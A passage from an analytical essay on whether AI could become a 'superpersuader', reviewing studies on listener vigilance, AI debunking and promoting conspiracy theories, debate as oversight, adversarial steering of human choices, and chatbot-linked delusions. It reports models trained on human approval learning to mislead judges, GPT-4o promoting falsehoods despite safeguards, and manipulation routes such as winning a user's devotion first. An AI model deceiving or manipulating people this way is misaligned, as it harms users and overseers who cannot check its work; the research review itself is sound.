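The listener in this model makes two large mistakes. She can't think of new explanations herself, and she doesn't allow for the fact that the persuader chose his after seeing the facts. Schwartzstein and Sunderam report broadly similar results when she is more sceptical of biased persuaders. In *Tailored Stories*, Aina studies a persuader who must offer his explanations before he knows what the listener will see, and finds that he can still influence her by supplying several at once.

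### How large the errors are

Small differences in the listener's errors greatly change the ceiling. Suppose the resident in the ten-website example gives each repeat only a fraction of the weight of an independent survey.

| Weight she gives each repeat | Belief after ten versions, from a prior of 1% |
|---|---|
| None (correct) | 2% |
| One tenth | 3.6% |
| Half | 31% |
| Full | 91% |

In the repetition experiments, ratings of truth rose only with the logarithm of the number of exposures, which suggests that people don't give repeats full weight. But the participants saw the same trivia repeatedly, not ten reports that seemed to come from different sources.

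Real listeners do not fully match the ideal. In the levers study, conversations moved listeners' opinion ratings towards the AI's side on average, across hundreds of issues. If the ratings measured only beliefs, and listeners had allowed correctly for the AI's choice of facts, the average shift should have been close to zero, unless the facts kept favouring the AI's side more than listeners had expected. But ratings of policies also reflect what people want, so the result doesn't show which assumption failed. Under a stricter test suggested by Kamenica and Gentzkow, listeners are probably not fully rational if persuasion leaves them systematically worse off.

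The ceiling for a real resident therefore depends on which errors she makes and how large they are. In all of these models, the economist assumes particular errors from the start, so we cannot use the mathematics to determine whether her ceiling is nearer to 2% or to 91%.

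## How well real listeners tell good arguments from bad

Psychologists have tried to find out which mistakes listeners actually make, and some of them conclude that people are much harder to fool than most of us think. They credit epistemic vigilance, the mental checks by which people judge whether a source and a claim deserve belief. If these checks work well, even the best possible message for a false claim might move a resident very little. The argument has five steps:

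1. Communication lasts only if speakers and listeners both benefit from it on average. Listeners who kept losing would have evolved to ignore what they heard.
2. Speakers can often gain by misleading people.
3. Humans still depend on communication more than any other animal, so they must have evolved ways to check what they hear.
4. These checks cover the source, the plausibility of the claim and the reasons given for it.
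5. Messages that run against people's interests or existing beliefs therefore mostly fail.

*Epistemic Vigilance* (Sperber, Clément and colleagues, 2010) sets out the first four steps. The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier, a co-author, defends the fifth at length in his book *Not Born Yesterday* (2020).

A reliable source needs both competence and goodwill. The owner of the car park behind the high street knows how many shoppers arrive by car, but residents have reason to doubt the number she gives them. Sperber and colleagues cite experiments in which even three-year-olds preferred informants who had been right before and who seemed well-meaning. By four, children expected a dishonest informant to say false things.

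An older experiment suggested that people believe first and check later. Daniel Gilbert and his colleagues showed participants statements about the meanings of unfamiliar words, such as "A Monishna is a star", and then a signal that the statement was true or false. Participants who were distracted during the signal tended to remember false statements as true. But participants could infer nothing more from learning that a Monishna isn't a star. When other researchers used statements that would matter if they were false, such as "Patrick is a good father", they no longer found automatic belief. People seem to check less when little depends on the answer. This is a reason to be cautious about persuasion experiments, in which listeners usually lose nothing by agreeing.

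The argument is weakest where it relies on listeners benefiting "on average". If a listener gains 1 unit from believing a true message and loses 3 from believing a false one, she benefits overall from believing everything she hears as long as fewer than a quarter of the messages are false. Evolution therefore requires only that harmful lies stay rare enough, and doesn't limit how convincing a particular lie can be.

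Sperber (2013) argues in *Speakers are honest because hearers are vigilant* that lies are rare largely because listeners check what they are told. Checking deters lies best when liars suffer for being caught. A person caught lying to her neighbours loses their trust, but an AI that runs a thousand anonymous accounts can abandon the one that was caught and keep using the rest.

### The record of mass persuasion

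Mercier thinks people make more mistakes by rejecting good information than by accepting bad. People who refuse vaccines, for example, have usually heard the correct account and dismissed it. In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, he said that fake news makes up at most 2% or 3% of what circulates on social networks, and that its readers are mostly people with extreme views who already agree with it. In the Second World War, by his account, the German authorities could no longer get Germans to believe their propaganda, so they tried to discredit the BBC.

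*Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany* (Adena and colleagues, 2015) found that Nazi broadcasts worked best where antisemitism had historically been high, and backfired where it had been low. Kalla and Broockman (2018) combined 49 field experiments on American general elections, and their best estimate of the effect of campaign contact and advertising on people's choice of candidate was zero.

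Mercier also doubts that opinions spread easily through copying. Economists have predicted "information cascades", in which each person follows those before her and a few early mistakes spread to everyone. He says this doesn't happen in experiments, because enough stubborn people ignore the others and stop the cascade. That offers some protection against a persuader who relies on correlation neglect.

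But this is a record of what human persuaders achieved, mostly with one-way messages. Mercier himself expects conversation to work much better. When researchers give people a logic puzzle and then a sound argument for the right answer, most change their minds easily, even if they were sure of the wrong one. He also thinks the philosopher Peter Singer would be far more persuasive if he could talk to each reader and answer their objections, which is roughly what an AI can do.

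The theory predicts that an AI can persuade people in conversation if its arguments are good, but not if they are bad. Mercier doubts that AI will become very persuasive mainly because few people will give a complicated argument the time it takes. He agreed with his interviewer that, for this reason, persuasiveness might level off not far above that of the most charismatic people.

The interview predates the large AI experiments, but *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) responds to them from a similar position. Felix Simon, who has written with Mercier about AI and misinformation, accepts that AI persuades people in experiments and says he would have been sceptical five years ago. He now calls persuasiveness the "easy" part and getting people's attention the hard part. This concession is significant because a shortage of attention limits how many residents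 will talk to an AI, but we can infer little from it about how far the AI can move those who do.

### Cults, scams and beliefs that cost little

Many people hold false beliefs that look like the work of a skilled persuader. Mercier's usual explanation is that they wanted the belief, or something that came with it, before anyone argued for it. People join cults mostly because they like the members and get practical benefits. Flat-earthers gain friends and the thrill of thinking they know something every scientist has missed.

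People also seldom act on such beliefs. An employee who sees her boss shredding documents is usually afraid to talk about it, but someone who says in public that an all-powerful CIA organised the attacks of 11 September 2001 doesn't seem to fear that the CIA will kill him for it. The belief has few consequences for him, so he has little reason to check it.

Beliefs that harm the people who hold them are harder to explain this way. The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, pressed Mercier on multilevel marketing, in which people buy products to resell and hope to earn money by recruiting others. Only the first few per cent can make a profit. Mercier suggested that many recruits enjoy the selling and lose little, but said he didn't know the data. He compared amateur share trading to gambling, which people take up without anyone talking them into it. He has never found a good explanation for why homeopathy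 is popular in France.

Fraud can also succeed without a large average effect. A scam that fools one person in a thousand barely changes the average, but if it reaches ten million people, it fools ten thousand of them.

If we count every false belief that spreads as one people already wanted, no case could refute the theory. A persuader can also use what people want. An AI that offered a lonely person company and status along with a doctrine might not need good arguments for the doctrine.

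Stanley Milgram's experiments at Yale in the 1960s are a more demanding test, because the request was plainly terrible. An experimenter told people to give a stranger what seemed to be increasingly dangerous electric shocks. Mercier points out that the 60% or so usually said to have gone all the way include many who suspected a trick. Among those who had no doubts, only about a quarter did, and the experimenter had to argue that science needed them to continue. But a quarter is still a lot, given that the only pressure came from one man in a lab coat at a famous university. People who check the source can still be badly misled by one they have good reason to trust.

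### Whether the checks work on a machine

Some gazelles that meet a pack of wild dogs jump up and down. Mercier explains that the dogs can rely on this as a sign of fitness because a sick or injured gazelle can't do it. Good writing used to work in a similar way. A letter that explained the traffic figures clearly and answered a resident's own worry showed that somebody had studied the subject and made an effort for her. A language model can write such a letter in seconds, whether or not the figures are right.

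Maynard (2026), in *The AI Cognitive Trojan Horse*, calls features such as an AI's fluency and helpfulness "honest non-signals". They are real, but they don't indicate knowledge or goodwill as they would in a person. People have learned to discount advertisements partly because they can see what the advertiser wants. A chatbot has no apparent motive, so it may never arouse their suspicion. Maynard offers this as a hypothesis and limits it to AI designed to be useful, but an AI with secret instructions to persuade could look just as disinterested.

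Some of the cues a machine lacks were never much use for detecting lies. According to Sperber and colleagues, people are bad at spotting lies from a speaker's behaviour, even when they have been trained and the liar is three years old. Asking what a speaker knows and stands to gain is more useful, and people can ask the same about the campaign or company behind an AI. Mercier expects people to judge AI text much as they judge photographs, by whose reputation would suffer if it proved false. They can do this when a newspaper publishes the text, but not when an anonymous account does.

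Vigilance is also partly learned. People grew more sceptical of advertising over the twentieth century, and Maynard thinks they might adjust to AI in the same way. A warning could speed this up. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) tested a warning that language models can sound confident while emphasising one side of an issue, and that someone can prompt them to persuade or manipulate. A more specific version also revealed which answer the AI was arguing for. In the microtargeting experiments, by contrast, pop-up warnings did not remove the advantage of ads matched to people's personalities. Telling people which answer an AI is arguing for may help more than telling them that a message fits their personality, but a dishonest campaign would not include either warning.

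### Conspiracy theories

Mercier's account implies, as he told 80,000 Hours, that if careful arguments didn't lead people to a conspiracy theory, careful arguments won't get them out of it either. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, found otherwise. More than 2,000 Americans described a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it, and GPT-4 answered that evidence in three rounds of conversation. Belief fell by about 20% on average, and the reduction lasted at least two months.

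The failed prediction is evidence in listeners' favor. Many of them apparently kept believing their conspiracy theory partly because nobody had answered their particular points well. But since the AI argued only against conspiracy theories, the experiment could not show whether it succeeded because it was right or because it argued well.

In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o argue either for or against a conspiracy theory that the listener was unsure about. Arguing for the theory raised belief about as much as arguing against it lowered belief. OpenAI's safeguards did little to prevent GPT-4o from promoting the theories. A later conversation that corrected the false claims reversed the new beliefs. Telling GPT-4o to use only accurate information greatly reduced its ability to promote a conspiracy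 theory.

These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that listeners check content closely, because truth gained no clear advantage even though the listeners had no firm opinion to defend. The AI did need false claims to promote a false theory, however, whereas made-up information added nothing in the levers study. This is probably because both sides of a policy question have plenty of true facts to support them, while very few true facts suggest that the moon landings were fake. For the false theory, the shortage of supporting facts limited an honest persuader much more than it helped listeners recognise a lie.

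### Right and wrong answers in a quiz

Quiz questions have known answers, so they allow a more exact comparison. In the quiz by Liu and colleagues, software randomly chose the questions on which a persuader should argue for the right answer. The table shows how many of the listeners' answers were right and how much the persuader changed the odds of a right answer.

| Persuader | Right without a persuader | Right when it argued for the right answer | Right when it argued for the wrong answer | Odds multiplied by truthful persuasion | Odds divided by deceptive persuasion |
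|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 70.2% | 78.0% | 62.4% | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 70.2% | 82.4% | 55.1% | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| DeepSeek v3 (partly different questions) | 75.3% | 83.6% | 57.8% | 1.7 | 2.2 |

Even when an AI argued for the wrong answer, people were right more than half of the time because of what they already knew. They had started from odds of about 2.4 to 1 in favour of the right answer. Claude roughly doubled those odds when it told the truth and roughly halved them when it lied, so people showed little sign of finding the true arguments more convincing.

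By another count, Claude's truthful arguments were more effective than its deceptive ones. The truthful arguments corrected, on balance, about 41% of the answers that would otherwise have been wrong, while the deceptive ones spoiled only about 22% of those that would have been right. But people who would have been wrong were probably less sure of their answers, so they may have been easier to move in either direction.

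Claude raised people's accuracy by 4.4 points more than the human persuaders did when it argued for right answers, and lowered it by 7.3 points more when it argued for wrong ones. Liu and colleagues note that accuracy started high, leaving more room for it to fall than to rise, which may partly explain why Claude's lead was larger for wrong answers.

The quiz also gave people few ways to check what they heard. They could not search the web, and they were told only that their partner might be a human or an AI and might or might not be helpful. Their main defence was to notice when a persuader had misled them and follow its advice less afterwards, which they did with the AI.

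### Debate and human approval

In all of these experiments, each listener heard only one persuader. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024) added an opponent. Two copies of a language model argued for different answers to a question about a story. The judge could not read the story, but software confirmed which of the debaters' quotations came from it. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% without a debate.

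The researchers made the debaters more persuasive partly through message search, in which a debater wrote several arguments and a model standing in for the judge picked the best. More persuasive debaters made the judges more accurate. Both debaters became more skilful, but this helped the one arguing for the right answer more, because the story contained better evidence for that side.

Later results were less impressive. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton et al., 2024) used weaker language models as judges across a wider range of tasks. Judges did better with a debate than with a single adviser who might be arguing for the wrong answer. Debate also clearly helped judges do better than they did alone when the debaters had a text the judges could not see, but results on other tasks were mixed. More capable debaters still made judges more accurate, though by less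 than in the earlier work.

When no opponent argues the other side, optimisation can favour false claims. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen and colleagues (2024) trained models on human approval, a standard way of making chatbots helpful, and then gave people a few minutes to judge the models' answers. Training made people approve of more answers, but the answers were no more likely to be correct. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by 24 percentage points for questions about a text and by 18 for programming problems.

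Although nobody had asked these models to deceive anyone, their training rewarded answers that people accepted, including some that were wrong in ways people didn't notice. Some faulty programs, for example, passed every test the human judges thought to run. These models are old now, but the same thing could happen wherever developers reward a system for convincing people who can't fully check its work.

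### Truth on average and the optimised falsehood

Even when true claims are more persuasive on average, a careful search can still find a false one that persuades people. Suppose letters making a true claim about the high street move residents by 3 points on average, and letters making a false claim move them by 1 point. In both groups, the effects of individual letters have a standard deviation of 1 point, and the campaigns can measure these effects exactly.

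| | Average letter, in points | Best of 100 letters, in points |
|---|---|---|
| True claim | 3 | 5.5 |
| False claim | 1 | 3.5 |

If both sides search equally hard, the true claim keeps its 2-point lead. But the best false letter beats an ordinary true one, so the false side can win if it alone searches. The false side would have to test more than a hundred thousand letters to match the best of 100 true ones.

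Vigilance could rule this out only if it stopped the best false letters, not just the average one. But search tends to select claims that listeners can't check. Suppose a letter contains ten false claims, and a resident rejects the whole letter if she catches one. If she has a 10% chance of catching each, she misses all ten 35% of the time (0.9^10). If the campaign finds claims that she has only a 1% chance of catching, she misses all ten 90% of the time.

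None of these experiments combined a large search for convincing falsehoods with listeners who knew the subject well and had much to lose by being wrong. Such listeners would probably resist better, at least when they could check the claims. A resident who reads in a letter that the local bakery has closed will discover the lie the next time she buys bread, but she may believe for years that shops in a small Dutch town lost a third of their customers after a similar closure.

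## Messages that would work without giving reasons

The strongest claim about superpersuasion is that some messages could move people by exploiting how the brain processes words, sounds or images, whether or not they find anything convincing. The highest levels of the ladder of persuasion depend on something like this. Even a letter full of lies works differently, because it gives a resident something to believe.

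The idea comes from adversarial examples, inputs that an attacker has altered slightly to make a computer program go wrong. The attacker might start with a photograph of a bear that an image classifier labels correctly. For each pixel, he calculates which change would make the label "truck" more probable, and shifts the pixel a little that way. The classifier's answer switches to "truck", while a person still sees a bear, perhaps with some faint noise. If brains have similar weaknesses, an odd string of words might make a resident sign a petition she doesn't agree with. The argument has four steps:

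1. Some state of the brain precedes every action.
2. Some sequence of words, sounds or images would put a given person's brain into that state.
3. An AI could find the sequence.
4. It could deliver the sequence in an ordinary conversation.

Brain states almost certainly precede actions, but this doesn't mean that words can produce every such state. Neuroscientists have triggered and suppressed seizures in rats with light, but only after inserting proteins that made certain neurons sensitive to it. Flashing screens can trigger seizures in people with photosensitive epilepsy, so some inputs bypass reasoning. But a seizure is a breakdown of normal brain activity, whereas walking to the town hall and signing a petition takes a long, orderly series of movements.

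### Caplan's ten words

The economist Bryan Caplan is confident that not even the greatest intelligence in the universe could find ten words that would make him kill himself. "Words don't work that way," he says.

Ten words can change what people do. "The building is on fire, leave by the back stairs" would empty most offices, but it works by giving people a reason to leave, and it fails if they can see that there is no fire. It is hard to imagine ten words that would give Caplan a good enough reason to die, so a ten-word message that led him to do so would have to work in some other way.

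As with longer scripts, people have tried only a tiny fraction of the possible ten-word strings, but everyday speech still tests a large number of them. If 8 billion people each heard a thousand new strings a day, and one string in a billion had an extreme effect on whoever heard it, there would be about 8,000 unexplained cases daily. Such strings must therefore be extremely rare in ordinary language, though we can infer little from this about strings that nobody would normally say.

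Caplan's claim is also narrow, because it concerns only ten words, one man and the most extreme act. It could be true even if months of conversation might lead him to give up his career, or a single sentence could sway someone who was undecided. And a message that failed on Caplan and nearly everyone else could, like a scam, still work on some people if an AI sent it to millions.

### Steering choices in the laboratory

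The nearest thing to an adversarial example for human decisions comes from Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*. They trained a neural network to predict people's next choice in a simple task from their earlier choices. They then used reinforcement learning to train a second program, the adversary, to steer the network's choices, and tested the adversary on real people.

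In one task, people repeatedly chose between two squares on a screen and won a cent whenever a smiley face appeared. Before each choice, the adversary decided which squares would pay. It had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square, so it couldn't favor its target by giving it more rewards. The 157 participants still chose the target 70% of the time. The researchers compared this with the 50% that might be expected from equal rewards, not with a control group.

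In simulations, the adversary succeeded by timing the rewards. It rewarded the target square until the player settled on it, then placed rewards on the other square when the player was unlikely to choose it. If a player tended to try the other square once and then return to the target, the adversary placed the reward on the other square just after she left it.

To use invented numbers, a participant might therefore choose the target 70 times and win 20 times, but choose the other square 30 times and win only three times. Her preference for the target could then be sensible, because in her experience it won nearly three times as often. The adversary misled people by controlling what they saw, much as a campaign does when it publishes only its favourable surveys.

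In another task, the adversary came closer to exploiting a weakness in how people process information. Participants had to press the space bar when they saw a common shape and do nothing when they saw a rare one, so they had no opinions to defend. The adversary could change only the order of the shapes over 350 trials. It put more of the rare shapes towards the end, when people made more mistakes, without bunching them so closely that people would become alert. Participants made 11.7 errors on average, compared with 9.5 when the order was random.

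The last task was a game of trust. In each of ten rounds, participants could invest up to 20 units, worth a cent each, with the adversary. The investment tripled, and the adversary decided how much to pay back. When the researchers trained it to maximise its own earnings, it repaid generously at first, then much less, and nothing in the final round, a method human swindlers have long used. It earned significantly more than a version trained to equalise the players' earnings.

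In all three tasks, the participants had only small sums at stake, and the adversary controlled almost everything relevant that happened to them. A persuader who writes to a resident about the high street has no such control over what she sees when she goes shopping.

### Steering the brain and the eye

Written sentences can also change brain activity in ways that a model predicts. In *Driving and suppressing the human language network using large language models* (2024), Tuckute, Sathe and colleagues scanned the language networks of five people, the brain regions that process language, as they read 1,000 six-word sentences. The researchers used these scans and GPT2-XL, an early language model, to predict the network's response to any sentence. They then searched about 1.8 million sentences for the 250 with the highest predicted response and the 250 with the lowest, and showed these to new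 people.

| New readers | High-response sentences, compared with ordinary ones | Low-response sentences, compared with ordinary ones |
|---|---|---|
| 3 people, all types of sentence mixed together | 85.7% higher | 97.5% lower |
| 4 people, each type shown in blocks | 12.9% higher | 56.6% lower |

The effect went in the same direction both times, but its size depended heavily on the design. The high-response sentences were odd, such as "Turin loves me not, nor will", while the low-response ones were plain, such as "We were sitting on the couch". The researchers found that the response depended largely on how surprising and how well-formed a sentence was. Sentences that are difficult to process probably require more work from the network. A campaign could use this to write a letter that takes more effort to read, but not to control what the reader believes afterwards.

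Tuckute and colleagues also used the model to alter random sentences step by step, which is closer to how image classifiers are fooled than searching existing sentences is. The results often looked like lists of words. Sentences designed to raise the response raised it by 57% in two readers, but those designed to lower it failed, most likely because the model had not been trained on anything like them. Simulated audiences have the same problem when a search moves too far from familiar messages.

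Producing a particular pattern of activity is also much harder than raising or lowering the overall level. *Generative causal testing to bridge data-driven models and scientific theories* (2024) describes an attempt to use a story to create a checkerboard pattern of activity in a person's prefrontal cortex. The researchers gave the target pattern to a program that normally reconstructs the meaning of language from brain scans, and presented the resulting text to the person. The theme changed as planned, but the text did not reliably produce the pattern. To change a resident's vote this way, an AI would also need to know which pattern in her brain amounts to supporting the closure.

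GPT2-XL is tiny by current standards, and newer models may do better. Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *Larger language models better align with neural representations of natural language* that larger models match the brain's responses to language more closely.

*Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) tested whether noise added to images to fool machines also affects people. In one experiment, participants saw two almost identical versions of a photograph and had to say which looked more like something it didn't show, such as a cat. One version contained noise that pushed image classifiers towards "cat". The other contained the same noise flipped from left to right, so that it was equally strong but no longer matched the picture. Participants could look for as long as they liked.

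In this and two similar experiments, each with nearly 400 people, participants chose the version the classifiers favoured about 3 to 7 percentage points more often than chance. Human vision is therefore slightly sensitive to some of the same patterns as machine vision, and the researchers found those patterns without access to anyone's brain. But they designed the choice so that participants could not base their answer on what the photograph plainly showed. Normally people would rely on that and the noise would hardly matter, whereas the same kind of noise can completely override the picture in a classifier.

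Earlier experiments used much stranger images, and some found that people could often guess the machine's answer. Dujmović and colleagues, in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (2020), tested whether this depended on the answer choices. One picture that a classifier confidently labelled "volcano" contained a fluorescent orange curve. People might pick "volcano" only because nothing else on the list was orange, so the researchers offered a lighter, a missile and a table lamp as alternatives. They argue that agreement between people and machines is weak and depends on the images and the design of the experiment.

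### What stands in the way

Attackers can often fool an image classifier thoroughly because they have a copy of it, so they can read its internal values, try a million inputs and reset it after each one. An AI talking to a person can't do any of these things to that person's mind.

The AI also knows very little about the state of her brain. Two computers can show the same picture on screen while running different operating systems, and an attack that works on one will usually fail on the other. Similarly, two residents may type the same complaint about parking while their brains differ in ways that would determine whether a trick worked. It is already hard to predict which argument will suit a particular person, and an AI would need far more detailed knowledge to exploit how her brain works.

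Text is a narrow channel, too. A small colour image of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers, each between 0 and 255. If an attacker shifts every number by 2, the total change is:

150,528 × 2 / 255 ≈ 1,180

This adds up to as much as moving 1,180 of the numbers from one end of the scale to the other. The change is spread too thinly for people to notice, but a classifier can combine the small changes. A ten-word sentence has only ten places to change, and readers would notice a strange word in any of them. This limit is weaker for voice and video, where an AI could make many small changes at once.

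Brain activity may also be hard to predict because, as with the weather, small differences can grow until a forecast becomes useless. If the error in an AI's estimate of a resident's brain state doubled every second, making the first estimate a thousand times more accurate would add only about ten seconds of useful prediction, since 2^10 is roughly 1,000.

But a persuader doesn't need to predict every neuron. Forecasters can't say in January whether it will rain on a particular day in July, but they know that July will be warmer. An AI could also adjust after each reply, as the adversary in the two-square task did after each choice. Unpredictability is therefore a strong objection to the idea that a fixed string of words could set off a precise series of actions, but a weaker one to the idea that gradual pressure could move someone towards a broad result.

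Finally, the AI can't rehearse on an exact copy of the listener. Dezfouli and colleagues' results give some idea of how much this matters. Their adversary, which had practised on an artificial player trained on human choices, got that player to choose its target 76.4% of the time. An adversary that had practised on a standard learning algorithm managed only 58.1% against the same player in the same task, which is less than a third of the first adversary's advantage over the 50% baseline.

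Adversarial images often fool classifiers other than the one the attacker practised on, so an attacker can sometimes succeed with only a rough copy of the target. But these images lose most of their effect on human viewers. An AI could practise on an accurate simulation of one person's brain and get much of the information it lacks from it, but nobody knows how to build such a simulation.

### Hypnosis

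Hypnosis may seem to show that words can already bypass reasons. Some hypnotised people feel less pain, or find an arm too heavy to lift, because the hypnotist has told them they will. If an AI could discover how this works, perhaps it could do the same to people who had never agreed to be hypnotised.

However, people who undergo hypnosis have usually chosen to, and they expect it to work. Some respond strongly and others hardly at all. It is also hard to tell how much hypnosis itself contributes. In an experiment from the 1960s, the psychologists Martin Orne and Frederick Evans told hypnotised people to pick up a venomous snake and throw acid at an assistant. Most obeyed, but so did people who were only pretending to be hypnotised. Participants later explained that they had trusted the experimenters to keep everyone safe, which the experimenters did. Anyone who had seen only the hypnotised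 group might have concluded that hypnosis can make people commit violence.

A car dealer can sell a car to someone who came in to buy one, but this doesn't mean that with a little more skill he could sell one to a passer-by. Similarly, what suggestion can do to a willing subject under hypnosis is weak evidence of what it could do to a resident who doesn't want to sign. An AI would first have to make her willing, most likely by winning her trust over many conversations.

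### Delusions and attachment in long chatbot use

Some people who talked to chatbots for weeks or months came to believe they had made a historic discovery, or that the chatbot was conscious and loved them. The press often calls this "AI psychosis", although it isn't a recognised diagnosis. Some of those who expect superpersuasion take these cases as evidence that AI can already "hack" people. They point out that some users wrecked their lives and gained nothing except a feeling of importance, and they expect more capable models to affect people who are less vulnerable.

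OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's users in a given week showed possible signs of psychosis or mania in their conversations, and that about 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to the chatbot. With 800 million weekly users, those percentages would be about 560,000 and 1.2 million people.

These numbers are large, but they don't measure what the chatbot caused. Roughly four people in a thousand have a psychotic disorder in a given year, so a random group of 800 million would include about 3.2 million even if chatbots didn't exist. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because OpenAI counted signs in a week's messages, not diagnoses. Still, a figure of 560,000 is possible whether chatbots caused no delusions or many thousands.

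One way to test whether chatbots cause delusions is to see whether new cases fall after a company makes its chatbot less agreeable. This would be more informative than comparing heavy users with other people, because someone who is becoming ill may start talking to a chatbot all night. If chatbots exploit a general weakness, long use should also make delusions more common among people with no earlier illness and no other obvious cause. Researchers couldn't ethically try to induce delusions, but they could randomly assign healthy volunteers to more or less agreeable chatbots and measure milder changes, such as how confident people become in a doubtful idea of their own.

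The known cases fit a vulnerable minority better than a weakness everyone shares, since most people use chatbots without anything similar happening to them. But who belongs to that minority changes over time, because someone who is grieving, isolated or badly short of sleep may be vulnerable for only a few months.

In many reported cases of these delusions, the user brought an idea and the chatbot agreed with it, elaborated on it and praised the user for having it. This process also has little in common with noise in a photograph. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it flattered people too much. Constant agreement from a chatbot that is always available can influence people strongly, but it mostly pushes them further in the direction they were already going, whereas a persuader has to bring them to a view it has chosen.

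An AI could try to persuade without giving reasons in two stages, first winning a user's devotion and then asking for something. Cult leaders do much the same, and the method requires no secret string of words. At OpenAI's rate of emotional attachment among users, a town of 20,000 chatbot users would contain about 30 people who might be susceptible in a given week. That would rarely be enough people to decide a local vote, but they might include someone with more influence, such as the leader of the council.

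## Whether an effective message keeps working in the world

The last premise of the argument from search is that the messages that score best in tests keep working when the AI uses them. In a test, residents read the letter about the high street because they are paid to. At home they can throw it away unopened, recognise it as campaign material, ask a neighbour who runs a shop about it, or read the other side's reply the next morning.

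### Listeners who learn the trick

Suppose a search finds an opening line that makes a letter 4 points more effective than an ordinary one, and each mailing halves this advantage because more residents have already seen the line. The advantage falls to 2 points, then to 1, and all later mailings combined add only as much as the first. To keep the full 4 points, the AI would need a new line each time, and residents would have to not notice what the lines had in common.

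Facts should stay persuasive for longer than rhetorical tricks. If a resident learns that a plan to restrict traffic on a street would still allow delivery vans before ten in the morning, she won't find this less relevant when she reads it again. AI's measured lead over human experts seems to come largely from such facts, so it may not shrink much as people adapt. A far larger lead would probably require unfamiliar techniques, which people could learn to recognise. Facts could also become somewhat less persuasive once residents know that an AI can produce forty of them for either side of any question.

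In his newsletter issue *AI #156 Part 2*, Zvi Mowshowitz discusses a case where this kind of adjustment has begun. An employment lawyer who used to receive grievances about as long as an email now sees some of about 30 pages, and suspects that people are using AI to write them. Mowshowitz suggests that the recipient use AI to shrink the 30 pages back to a paragraph. The length of a complaint no longer shows that somebody put effort into it. But he also quotes the finance writer Patrick McKenzie, who points out that some words remain effective however easy they become to produce. For example, under the US Constitution's guarantee of due process, a valid plea remains valid even if nobody put effort into writing it.

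Knowing that they are talking to a machine doesn't always help people resist persuasion. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes studies in which people discussed questions such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. The researchers told some participants that their partner was a chatbot and others that it was a person, but a language model wrote all the replies and argued against each participant's initial view. People who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more. In pilot studies, participants had rated AI as harder to persuade than people, often because they thought it had no real opinions or only fixed ones, so people apparently saw little point in arguing with it.

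The result may not hold for politics, because few people care much about when to exercise, and a resident may argue harder about her own street. But if it does hold, a law that requires chatbots to identify themselves could make them more persuasive. The result also depends on why people argue. Someone who raises objections to test a case, not to persuade the other side, has as much reason to object to an AI as to a canvasser.

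### Opponents with the same tools

In the experiment with coached debaters, the humans moved listeners by about 10 points and the AI by about 14. If a resident heard a coached human and the AI argue opposite sides about the high street, and the effects simply subtracted, the AI's side would gain about 4 points. If both sides had equally persuasive AIs, neither would gain anything, even if both AIs were far more persuasive than any human. Real effects won't subtract exactly, because each side can answer the other, and the debate experiments suggest that the side with better evidence gains from the exchange.

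Equal models don't make equal campaigns, however. Write R for the share of residents each side reaches and e for its average effect on them:

net shift = R₁ × e₁ − R₂ × e₂

If each side's message shifts opinion by 10 points among the people it reaches, but one side reaches 60% of the town and the other 20%, the first gains a net 4 points. Money could therefore decide the outcome between equally skilled sides by buying wider reach. Some persuaders, such as the seller of a particular useless vitamin pill, also have no organised opponent.

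An opponent also has to know what a message said in order to answer it. The campaign's rivals can get a copy of a letter and publish a reply within a day, but a conversation with a chatbot is private. Daily Maverick's *Is your AI chatbot manipulating you?* (2026) argues that watchdogs can't track such messages because only the user sees them. Rivals could pose as residents and question the campaign's chatbot, but it might give a suspected rival different answers than it gives a worried shop owner.

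### Getting anyone to listen

Across a whole town, persuasion depends on two numbers:

average effect on the town = share of residents reached × average effect on those reached

The table uses invented figures.

| Method | Share reached | Effect on those reached, in points | Effect on the town, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaflet | 40% | 1 | 0.4 |
| AI conversation | 2% | 14 | 0.3 |
| AI conversation, twice as persuasive | 2% | 28 | 0.6 |
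| AI conversation, five times the reach | 10% | 14 | 1.4 |

The AI in the second row is fourteen times as persuasive as the leaflet, yet it has less effect overall. Doubling its persuasiveness would be a remarkable scientific result, but it would put the AI only slightly ahead.

Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, considered both steps, which political scientists call "receive" and "accept". They used two survey experiments and a simulation of real campaigning to compare chatbots with ordinary campaign methods. As Simon reports their estimates, persuading one voter costs $48 to $75 with a chatbot and $100 with traditional methods, including the cost of reaching people. A campaign with $1 million would therefore persuade about 13,000 to 21,000 people instead of 10,000. The saving is worthwhile, but small given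 how little an AI conversation costs to produce.

Getting attention is hard mainly for persuaders who have to interrupt people. A company whose chatbot answers hundreds of millions of users a week doesn't have this problem. Daily Maverick describes a hypothetical nurse who has told her hospital's AI platform about her burnout, her divorce and her unpaid bills, and then asks it whether to accept extra shifts at a reduced rate. Because she started the conversation and wants advice, the "receive" step would already be complete if the hospital had instructed the chatbot to fill its rota.

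### Conversations before three elections

The most direct evidence about voters comes from *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, which Lin, Czarnek and colleagues published in Nature in December 2025. Before national elections in the United States, Canada and Poland, they randomly assigned participants to talk to an AI that supported one of the leading candidates. Brief chats moved people in all three countries towards the candidate they had liked less, according to Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*.

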